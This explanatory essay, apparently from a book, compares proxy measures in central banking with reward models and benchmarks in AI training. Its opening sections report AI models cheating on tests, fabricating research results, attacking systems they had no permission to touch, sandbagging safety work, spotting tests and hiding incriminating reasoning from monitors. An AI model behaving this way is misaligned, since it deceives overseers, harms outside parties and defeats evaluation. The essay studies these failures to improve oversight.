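For example, suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than all of these tasks if cheating counts as failure, but longer than all of them if it counts as success.

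All three ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated are biased. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a weakness in the test. Leaving them out can make the remaining set of tasks too easy, because a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out gave METR no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

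METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. OpenAI had provided some of those scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

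Rogero reports that METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also tried to hack, in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another set of programming tasks. It is less clear whether stronger models generally cheat more. Of three comparisons he cites, two found that they do, one with the exception of OpenAI's GPT models and the other with the exception of Claude models. The third found that stronger models cheat less.

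### What developers reported in 2026

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that its own staff had seen similar behaviour, with the model cheating on tasks and making up research results. In one case, it changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this, the model found that its script had just filled in the known answer.

OpenAI estimated how often such behaviour would occur by having the new model continue real work sessions from inside the company while a monitoring model looked for misconduct. Seriously objectionable actions were rare, but GPT-5.6 Sol took them more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the new model is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, an effect that can be stronger when its instructions emphasise persistence.

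Anthropic tests its models on impossible tasks, where hacks are easy to recognise because no honest solution can pass. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to hack lowered the rate to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible computer-use tasks, the instruction also reduced hacking by Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 hacked more with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

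According to Rogero, in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. OpenAI then built a new test for this kind of behaviour. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model has to obtain a secret text called a flag, and planted a second copy of the flag in infrastructure outside the task. A model could get that copy only by attacking a system it had no permission to attack.

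OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, made a substantial attack on the planted systems in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, made no such attack. It solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs and ended the rest without a flag.

During Astra's training, OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions whenever it detected them in other tasks. It had not trained Astra on planted flags, so the result is some evidence that the effect of the penalties generalised to a new situation. OpenAI also compared the two models on 54,218 tasks from its staff's work, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Less serious flags, including those for reward hacking, were also rarer for Astra.

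METR had warned in 2025 that penalizing detected cheating also rewards cheating that the detector misses. It preferred to fix the scorer whenever someone found a hack, and it advised developers to look harder if obvious cheating disappeared. That advice applies to the change from 55.4% to zero.

Findings in the system card justify closer scrutiny. In the comparison on staff tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that the model suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which makes it harder to monitor. Transformer, a news site, quoted an OpenAI monitoring researcher who was "very worried" that Astra deliberately does badly on safety-related tasks it dislikes.

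When OpenAI removed every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. But this filter would miss any case in which Astra suspected a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still considered low rates of misconduct weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often wrote that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

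The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra still broke rules to solve hard problems. It gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for instance by using false identities to get malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. The clear rule therefore reduced Astra's violations far more than METR's warnings had reduced o3's.

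OpenAI also reports that in AISI's test, Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised the messages as automated. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. The results are less alarming if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, and AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

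## Telling lasting divergence from noise

OpenAI found attacks on planted systems in 55.4% of one model's runs and in none of a newer model's. Either the newer model had stopped misbehaving or the test had stopped detecting it. Whenever a proxy and the true objective give different readings, a controller similarly has to ask whether the difference is real or comes from the measurement.

Some gap between core and headline inflation is normal. The Bank of Canada watches core inflation because it differs from headline inflation in the short run, and a core measure that never differed would add no information. A large gap in one month is therefore weak evidence that the core measure is faulty. It is more useful to know whether gaps usually close, how long this takes, and which measure moves when they do.

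### Tests for a core inflation measure

The simplest test compares average core and headline inflation over a decade or two. The two averages should be about equal, so the mean of $D_t$, which is core minus headline inflation, should be close to zero.

The relation should also be stable. If core inflation is half a point too low for ten years and half a point too high for the next ten, the average gap is zero, but the measure has misled the central bank for twenty years. Economists therefore repeat their tests on different periods and check whether the estimates change.

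Another test asks whether today's gap predicts what headline inflation does next. Cogley used it in 2002, as did several other economists around that time. With $V$ for headline inflation and $h$ for the number of months or quarters ahead, the regression is

$$V_{t+h} - V_t = \alpha + \beta D_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}.$$

Ideally $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so that when core inflation is one point above headline inflation, headline inflation then rises by one point on average. (Cogley subtracted core from headline inflation, so his ideal coefficient was −1.) In August 2025 headline inflation in Canada was 1.9% and the gap was 1.1 points. With $\beta = 1$, the forecast would have been 3.0%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it would have been about 2.45%, because a rise in headline inflation would close only half of the gap.

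A gap can also close because core inflation moves. By November 2025 the Canadian gap had shrunk to 0.6 points because headline inflation had risen to 2.2% and the core measures had fallen to 2.8%. Rich and Steindel (2007), in *A Comparison of Measures of Core Inflation*, mention a stricter test by Marques, Neves and Sarmento, which requires the gap to predict later changes in headline inflation but not in core inflation. The blog Money and Banking similarly compared two American core measures. When inflation excluding food and energy departed from median inflation, it usually returned to the median, which suggests that the median was closer to the trend.

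The regression can pass an uninformative measure of core inflation, and this weakness matters a great deal in Canada. Suppose inflation is 2% plus random noise, and someone proposes the constant 2% as a core measure. Whenever headline inflation is 3%, the gap is −1, and on average inflation then falls by one point. The constant passes with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, even though it contains no information about current inflation. In a country that usually hits its target, a core measure should therefore have to forecast inflation better than the target does. The problem is smaller in the American data that Rich and Steindel used, because inflation there was very persistent and did not keep returning to one level.

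### Results for the United States and Canada

Rich and Steindel compared four measures of American core inflation up to 2004: inflation without food and energy, inflation without energy only, the weighted median, and a smoothed average that Cogley proposed in *A Simple Adaptive Measure of Core Inflation* (2002). Cogley's measure gives the latest quarter a weight of 0.125 and each earlier quarter 0.875 times the weight of the one after it. He designed it to follow sudden, lasting changes in inflation. Even so, after a lasting one-point jump in inflation, the measure takes six quarters to register more than half of the jump. A smaller weight on the latest quarter would filter out more noise but lengthen the delay.

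When Rich and Steindel used the price index for personal consumption expenditure from 1959, all four measures averaged close to headline inflation. From 1978, the weighted median and Cogley's measure averaged somewhat higher than headline inflation, and the difference was statistically significant for the median. Cogley's measure averages past figures, so it should be too high in decades when inflation was mostly falling.

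To see how well the measures followed the trend, Rich and Steindel estimated the trend with a filter that removes swings shorter than eight years. The filter uses data from before and after each date, so a central bank can use it to evaluate a core measure afterwards but not to detect a change as it happens.

Rich and Steindel ran the regression for horizons of one to twelve quarters and also used it to forecast data that had not been used to estimate it. No measure was consistently best, even when they added unemployment or other signs of economic slack. The ranking changed with the price index, the test and the period, and some coefficients in the forecasting equations were unstable. Their explanation is that temporary price changes have different sources at different times, so no fixed method of removing them always works. They found no compelling reason to focus on inflation excluding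 food and energy, and noted that Hogan, Johnson and Laflèche had reached a similar conclusion about Canadian measures in 2001.

Later Canadian results also depend on the period studied. Scotiabank compared CPI-trim, CPI-median and CPIXFET, which leaves out food, energy and indirect taxes. Its economists simulated core and headline inflation together without correcting the forecasts along the way, so errors could build up as they would in real use. CPIXFET gave the best forecasts of headline inflation over 2018–2025, but its lead was smaller over 2021–2025, and CPI-trim was best over the last eight quarters. CPI-trim was also the only measure to capture the peak of inflation, though it generally overestimated inflation before and after.

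All the measures beat a random walk, which forecasts that inflation will stay where it is. That forecast is easy to beat when inflation is returning from a peak to its target. In the comparison by Kronick and colleagues, the core measures did not consistently beat a similar benchmark, headline inflation itself. Over 33 years, they had matched headline inflation on average to within a tenth of a point.

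### How much sixty months can show

Suppose the monthly gap has averaged 0.3 percentage points over five years, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the months are independent, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{60}} = 0.052,$$

so the average is 5.8 standard errors from zero. Chance would almost never produce this.

But the months are not independent. The yearly inflation rates for March and April share eleven of their twelve monthly price changes, so even if those changes were unrelated, the two rates would have a correlation of 11/12. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between one month's gap and the next, and suppose it fades geometrically, to $\rho^2$ after two months and so on. In a long series, the standard error grows by a factor of

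$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 4.4, which raises the standard error to 0.225. The sixty months therefore estimate the average gap about as precisely as three independent months would. The gap is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The formula slightly overstates the error in a series this short, and the exact calculation puts the gap at 1.45 standard errors.

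The range within two standard errors of the average is about −0.15 to 0.75, so the data are consistent with a core measure that has no bias or one that is three quarters of a point too high. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that the averages are equal. The average would be two standard errors from zero only after more than ten years of similar data. Even with 33 years, the range would extend nearly 0.2 points either side of the average.

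A year or two of data can easily mislead, as recent Canadian figures show. In the summer of 2025, both preferred core measures were well above headline inflation. Carmichael (2026), in *BoC’s key inflation gauges dip below its 2% target*, reported that by June 2026 CPI-median had fallen to 1.9% and CPI-trim to 1.8%. In September, headline inflation was 3.1%. Anyone who had subtracted a point from the core measures, assuming the 2025 gap was permanent, would have made them much too low.

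### Looking for the cause

A central bank can often learn more by finding out why a gap opened than by waiting for more months of data. For instance, when Canada's consumer carbon tax ended, it was clear without a statistical test that the part of the gap this caused would disappear after a year.

Sometimes the measure itself causes the divergence. CPI-trim is too high when a few prices keep falling sharply while most rise moderately, as with the phone plans in the earlier example. Economists at Desjardins, a Canadian financial group, tried to correct CPI-trim and CPI-median for this bias. According to The Logic, their corrected average for one January was 3.0%, compared with the official 3.4%, and they argued that the Bank could keep interest rates too high for too long if it ignored the difference. The bias should last as long as the price changes stay lopsided, which could be a few months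 or several years.

The Bank of Canada also has a model, PULSE, that separates lasting inflation into pressure common to many prices and pressure in particular sectors. *PULSE check* (Uzeda, 2025) found that common pressure accounted for most lasting inflation, but that sectors, especially housing, had added more since 2021. It also found that PULSE is less prone to large revisions than CPI-common. If a gap comes from housing costs, staff can look at rents and construction to judge how long it will last.

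Searching for causes is risky because a committee that dislikes a reading can usually find a reason to discount it. Arseneau and Ducharme (2026), in *Canada Watch*, renewed a complaint that the Bank appeared to choose core measures selectively to support its decisions. Even an honest committee can fool itself this way. With five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one false signal is 23%. Core measures are related, so the real figure would be lower. A bank can limit the problem by stating in advance which measure it will test and what would change its mind.

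### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

A bank that fails to notice lasting inflation may have to keep interest rates high for longer later. If it overreacts to temporary inflation, it slows the economy for nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the gap will last, $W$ the cost of waiting if it does, and $F$ the cost of acting if it doesn't. Acting is better when $pW > (1-p)F$, which means

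$$p > \frac{F}{F+W}.$$

If waiting does twice as much harm as a false alarm, the bank should act once the probability exceeds one third. A conventional significance test does not account for this difference in harm.

Suppose that before looking at the sixty months, economists at the bank thought one gap in five would last. An average of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.225 is about 2.4 times as likely if the true gap is 0.3 as it is if the true gap is zero. This raises the probability from 20% to 38%, so the bank should act even though the result is not statistically significant. If waiting and a false alarm cost the same, it should wait. (The calculation flatters the case for acting a little, because it assumes that a lasting gap would be exactly the size observed.)

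### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories use cumulative-sum charts to detect when a machine has drifted from its setting, and a central bank could use one to watch a proxy. The chart starts at zero and each month adds the new gap minus an allowance $k$, but never goes below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + D_t - k).$$

An alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a limit $H$. $k$ is usually set to half the shift one wants to detect, so a bank worried about a lasting gap of 0.3 points would use 0.15. If the first four gaps are 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, $S_t$ is 0.35, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.20. Scattered positive gaps mostly cancel out, while a lasting one pushes the total up month after month. A second chart with the signs reversed can watch for negative gaps.

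A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a lasting gap. If monthly gaps are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.4, then by a standard approximation a limit of 1.6 gives a false alarm about every 13 years and detects a lasting gap of 0.3 after about 10 months on average. Raising the limit to 2.0 reduces false alarms to about one every 28 years but increases the average detection time to about 13 months.

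If the gaps are correlated from month to month, the chart gives far too many false alarms. A temporary gap of 0.4 reaches a limit of 2.0 if it lasts eight months. One remedy is to chart only the surprise in each month's gap, which with a correlation of 0.9 is $D_t - 0.9D_{t-1}$. But a lasting gap of 0.3 then adds only 0.03 to each surprise after the first month. For the same rate of false alarms, detection now takes nearly seven years, because correlated months provide little independent data and a better chart cannot make up for that.

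### Checking a reward model on current outputs

A developer can collect independent evidence much faster than a central bank, which gets one new inflation figure a month. If 1,000 human judgements are too few, the developer can pay for another 1,000 this week.

The most direct audit measure for a reward model is fresh human judgements of the current trained model's outputs. The developer takes a random sample of recent prompts, has the current and previous versions answer each one, and asks people which answer they prefer without telling them which version wrote it. If the reward model scores the new version higher in 70% of pairs but people prefer it in only 45%, the proxy indicates an improvement and the audit measure indicates a decline. With 400 independent judgements, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 45% is two standard errors below an even split.

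The judgements also have to be independent. If 20 people each judge 50 pairs, each person's tastes affect all 50 of their judgements. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person, the 1,000 judgements are equivalent to only about 170 independent ones. Hiring more people therefore helps more than giving the same people more pairs.

Developers often report a reward model's accuracy on human choices held out from its training, but this accuracy can stay high while the reward model becomes useless for further training. In a hypothetical example, the reward model agrees with people on 91% of ordinary pairs of answers but on only 10% of pairs in which one answer contains made-up references. If such pairs make up 1% of the held-out data, accuracy on that data is about 90%. Training against the reward model then teaches the language model to make up references, because they score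 well. Once 40% of new pairs include such an answer, accuracy on current outputs falls to 59%. Accuracy on the held-out data is still 90%, since neither the data nor the reward model has changed.

Some of the mathematics checkers that Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested failed in this way. A developer should therefore sample current outputs at random to estimate the overall error, and also check extra outputs that received very high rewards, because optimisation concentrates the mistakes there.

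Hidden tests are useful for code because the model cannot see them and is not rewarded for passing them, so a program that memorises the visible test cases will usually fail. They become somewhat less useful if the developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on them, because this also selects versions that score well through luck or weaknesses in the tests. Experts can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for, as OpenAI's testers partly did with GPT-4o, but they work slowly and may disagree.

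False alarms also do more harm in some settings than in others. OpenAI needed about a day to restore an earlier GPT-4o. A developer with a good earlier version loses relatively little by withdrawing a new one by mistake, so it should act on weaker evidence than a central bank would need to change interest rates.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Developers have used SWE-bench to check whether training on coding tasks produces models that can do real software work. For each problem, the model gets a description of a fault in a real project and the code as it was before the repair. Its solution passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

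OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that were not in the description. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description did not specify.

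The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, so it overstates the share of flawed problems in the full set. It amounts to 82 problems, so if all the others are sound, 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the full set was invalid and noted that the rate depends on how strictly reviewers judge. Experts can disagree about what a competent programmer should infer from the same problem.

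A model that failed all 82 of those problems could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so slow progress near the top may have been partly due to the tests. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included information from later release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not mention. OpenAI found that its own model and models from Anthropic and Google could all reproduce original repairs or details of problem descriptions. The benchmark was therefore rejecting some good solutions and giving credit for some remembered answers.

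OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher reviewed these, and a group of software engineers reviewed them separately.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
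|---|---|---|
| Size of full set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Problems judged flawed | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Flawed share of full set | at least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The engineers were more willing than the agents to call a task broken, especially when its tests were too weak to catch an incomplete repair. They chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the full set, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so those tasks may contain further faults.

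The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Weak tests or cheating could explain some of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. The models probably did improve a great deal, but we can't tell from the scores how much.

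### When the audit measure is a proxy too

SWE-bench was an audit measure, and it needed an audit. This can happen at every level, because hidden tests, human judges and expert reviewers are all proxies for what the developer wants. Let $g$ be the share of solutions that are really good, $a$ the share of good solutions that pass the audit, and $b$ the share of bad ones that pass. The pass rate is

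$$ga + (1-g)b.$$

With $g = 0.6$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.1$, the pass rate is 61%. Suppose training then makes bad solutions more convincing, so that $b$ rises to 0.4 while $g$ and $a$ stay the same. The pass rate rises to 73%, although the solutions are no better. A developer that corrected the pass rate using year-old estimates of $a$ and $b$ would conclude that about 74% of solutions were good.

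To avoid this, the developer can have experts examine a small random sample of current solutions, including some that passed, and estimate $a$ and $b$ again. It also helps to combine audits that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as hidden tests and an AI judge. Checking has to stop somewhere, usually with careful human judgement, and a shared mistake at that level will go unnoticed.

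A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test poses a harder problem, because more testing may not help. If a developer sees no misconduct in 1,000 independent runs, it can normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. If nobody knows how many tests the model recognised, the developer can't use the clean record to put a useful limit on the rate of misconduct in ordinary use.

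To limit the problem, a developer can make tests more like real work, or vary the clues that distinguish the two and see whether the model's behaviour changes with them. The developer can also review a random sample of real sessions after the model has finished. The model cannot tell which sessions the developer will review, though it may behave well in all of them if it expects occasional reviews. Misconduct in a real session may already have done harm by the time a reviewer finds it.

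## Rules for correcting, rebuilding or replacing the proxy

Once a controller is fairly sure that a gap between the proxy and the objective will last, it has to decide how much to change. Aiming for a different value of the same proxy costs little, while withdrawing a product can cost a great deal. It usually makes sense to start with the mildest response that could fix the fault.

| Response | When to use it | What the controller does | Main cost | How it can fail |
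|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the set point | The gap is steady and its size is known | Aims for a different value of the same proxy | People may think the objective has changed | The gap closes and the new set point is wrong |
| Re-estimate the proxy | The measure is sound but its data are out of date | Collects new data and fits the same kind of measure again | Data, computing and staff time | The new data repeat the old mistake |
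| Replace the proxy | The fault comes from how the measure works | Tests a different measure against the old one, then switches | A break in the record | The new measure has faults nobody has found yet |
| Demote the proxy | No single measure stays reliable | Keeps it as one indicator among several | Outsiders find decisions harder to check | The controller picks whichever indicator suits it |
| Stop and roll back | The system is doing harm, or nobody can explain the gap | Suspends the proxy and restores an earlier state | Lost progress | The earlier state has the same fault |

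A controller doesn't have to work through these steps in order. After a quick change to the system prompt, OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o without first trying to repair the reward. The newer version was already flattering users, and a better one was available.

### Moving the set point for core inflation

If core inflation consistently runs 0.4 percentage points above headline inflation, holding core at 2% leaves headline at 1.6%. A central bank with a 2% target for headline inflation therefore has to steer core to 2.4%.

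The bank doesn't know the lasting gap, so it has to estimate it. Let $\hat d_t$ be its estimate in quarter $t$ and $D_t$ the gap it observes, core minus headline. A cautious bank could close a tenth of the difference between the two each quarter:

$$\hat d_t = \hat d_{t-1} + 0.1\,(D_t - \hat d_{t-1}), \qquad \text{set point} = 2\% + \hat d_t.$$

If the estimate starts at zero and the gap stays at 0.4, the estimate after $n$ quarters is $0.4\,(1 - 0.9^n)$. It reaches 0.04 after one quarter and 0.21 after seven, so half the correction takes nearly two years. Headline inflation is below target during the correction. If the bank hits its set point for core inflation throughout, the price level ends up about 1% lower than if headline inflation had stayed on target.

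A faster rule that closes 25% of the difference at each update gets halfway in three quarters and loses only about 0.4% on the price level. But it reacts more to temporary gaps. The end of Canada's carbon tax lowered headline inflation by about 0.6 percentage points for a year. By the end of that year, the slow rule would have raised the set point by 0.2 points because of the tax change alone, and the fast rule by 0.4. A central bank should therefore remove any effect that it knows will end by a certain date before it updates the estimate.

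Ordinary noise also moves the set point. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.4 points and a month-to-month correlation of 0.9, the slow rule's estimate will have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points even when there is no lasting gap.

The rule also assumes that the bank's own decisions don't change the gap. Canada's CPIX excludes mortgage interest but headline inflation includes it, so raising the interest rate pushes headline inflation up relative to CPIX. Under the rule, the bank would then lower the set point for CPIX, which would require another rate rise. To avoid this, the bank would have to exclude mortgage interest from the comparison.

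### Why a maximiser has no set point to move

Suppose a reward model overrates every answer by 0.4. The developer could subtract 0.4 from all the scores, but this would achieve nothing. For any constant $c$,

$$E[U - c] = E[U] - c,$$

so every behaviour loses the same amount and the best one is still the best. A KL penalty doesn't change this. With the penalty, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to $Q\,e^{U/\lambda}$, and subtracting $c$ multiplies all of these by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one.

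In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) shifted and rescaled their learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. They could choose the mean freely because human comparisons don't determine it.

To correct a proxy reward, a developer has to change the scores of some answers relative to others. Suppose a padded answer scores 2.6 and a concise one 2.2, although people prefer the concise one. Subtracting 0.4 from both scores leaves the padded answer ahead. Subtracting 0.5 from padded answers alone puts the concise one first, but the developer has to know that padding is the problem and be able to recognise it.

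*IR³* (2026) describes four ways to correct the proxy once a developer has split the learned reward into a legitimate part and a part that comes from hacking. The developer can train on the legitimate part alone, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, cap it, or generate several answers and train on those that score well without it.

The ceiling on average hacking reward is the closest thing a maximiser has to a set point. The penalty's weight rises automatically when the average is above the ceiling and falls when it is below. A developer could lower the ceiling without refitting the reward, but the ceiling limits only the kinds of hacking that the split has identified.

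### Retraining the reward model on new comparisons

The usual way to change a learned reward's shape is to collect human comparisons of the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Christiano and colleagues showed early on why this is necessary. They trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They normally collected choices throughout training, but also tried using only choices from the beginning.

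Using only the early choices gave poor results. In Pong, a table tennis game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the same rally repeated endlessly. The choices in this test came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the failure. As the program's play changed, it encountered situations that the early clips didn't cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

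Bai, Jones, Askell and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this practice to a large language model at Anthropic. They updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks. Their reward models were unreliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers. Their best model so far could supply such answers. Each round, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model, then a new language model against it. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions at once.

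They also tested whether the gain came just from having more data. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, and another learned from the same number split evenly among the initial model, a model that picked the best of several answers (best-of-$n$ selection), and the models updated weekly. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained against the mixture. This rules out the quantity of data as the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-$n$ selection.

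The updates did not remove overoptimisation either. People's ratings of the updated models still differed from the reward model's predictions. The crowdworkers also often preferred answers with broken web links, and more comparisons from the same people would only have taught the reward model that preference more reliably.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Claude and Meta's Llama 2 projects with showing that repeated rounds of RLHF can greatly improve a model. Researchers knew less about how the rounds affect overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds. They replaced the human judges with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, which compared answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The language model had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

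With a single round, the true score fell below zero once training had moved the language model about 200 nats of KL divergence from its start. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point with every tested method of combining the data. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or a sample of constant size, was also much better than a single round, so the new answers helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

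The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping all the data also increases the training needed each round. If every round adds the same number of comparisons, the fourth reward model takes four times as much training as the first, and the four together take ten times as much. The simulated judge was perfectly consistent, unlike human judges, so rounds with human judges may help less.

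*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that retraining helps more when developers do it more often, but training models from scratch each time takes too much compute. Its method instead makes small updates to both models as new comparisons arrive. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the trained model's current answers to adjust the reward model at every step, as a form of self-supervised learning. This is much cheaper than hiring judges, but it can't reveal a preference that no judge has expressed.

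### When the measure itself has to change

Retraining the reward model sometimes fails completely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studied models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing. Patterns that earned high reward spread to most of the responses, and even to the trained model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had discovered, but the hacking continued, and accuracy on a test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%.

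This is hard to reconcile with the simulated rounds, where retraining clearly helped, possibly because the simulated judge was right by definition and every new comparison corrected a mistake. If real judges like a pattern, at least when they see it only once, new comparisons may reinforce the proxy's preference for it.

The method that worked kept the reward model but added penalties, which it discovered and updated during training. This let the language model train for longer and reach higher quality. But the method can penalise a pattern only after it has appeared in the language model's answers, and each test covered one narrow task.

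Bai and colleagues found a fault in their reward model that more data of the same kind could not have fixed. To collect data on harmlessness, they had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and choose the more harmful of two answers. The reward model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. The models trained with it started recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved this, and the researchers planned to measure the same objective differently, by asking workers for the best answer instead of the worst.

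A rubric criterion no longer helps to tell answers apart once every answer meets it. *RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write scripts, tracks when all eight scripts in a group first get full marks on a criterion. More of the original criteria reached this point as training went on, so reaching it is a natural trigger for replacing a criterion.

*RARE* also shows how to test a replacement. Starting from the same saved model, the researchers trained for 20 more steps, once with the old rubric and once with a revised one. They kept the data in the same order and scored the results with a fixed set of other metrics. The revised rubric led by an average of 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after twenty across three styles of script. Three starting points are few, but the design isolates the effect of the rubric much better than comparing last month's model with this month's.

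*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a model for research tasks, so that the criteria can change as the model finds new evidence or behaves in new ways.

### Demoting the proxy and rolling back

If no replacement is clearly better, a controller can keep the old proxy but rely on it less. The Bank of Canada did this with money growth after 1982, using the figures to check its forecasts. Averaging a proxy with other indicators also reduces the effect of its errors. If one of four equally weighted indicators reads a point too high, their average is only a quarter of a point too high, though averaging doesn't help if all four have the same error.

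Wolf and colleagues tested a similar idea by averaging the scores of the reward models from all the rounds so far. With small reward models, the average did no better than the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, it came close to the best method by the fourth round, and so did using the lowest score that any reward model gave each answer. These methods use more computing because every reward model has to score every answer.

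Rolling back means restoring the trained model as well as the proxy. In the simulations, some runs started each round from the latest language model and others from the original. Starting from the original was the most reliable. Runs that continued from the latest model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A better reward model did not undo what the language model had learned from the worse one.

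Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest model worked better than continuing from the latest model, but it could not rescue the most badly overoptimised runs. A developer should therefore save a copy of the weights before each change of reward. Returning to a saved copy also discards anything useful the model has learned since. A central bank has no saved copy of the economy, so it can reverse its interest rate but not the effects of a year at the wrong rate.

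### Why an incomplete proxy needs regular updating

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete proxy must fail. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. A machine then raises the proxy's value as far as it can. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the machine can improve one attribute only by making another worse.

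Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. A simpler invented version has only revenue $a$ and well-being $k$, with $a + k \le 0$ as the limit on resources and

$$V = -e^{-a} - e^{-k}$$

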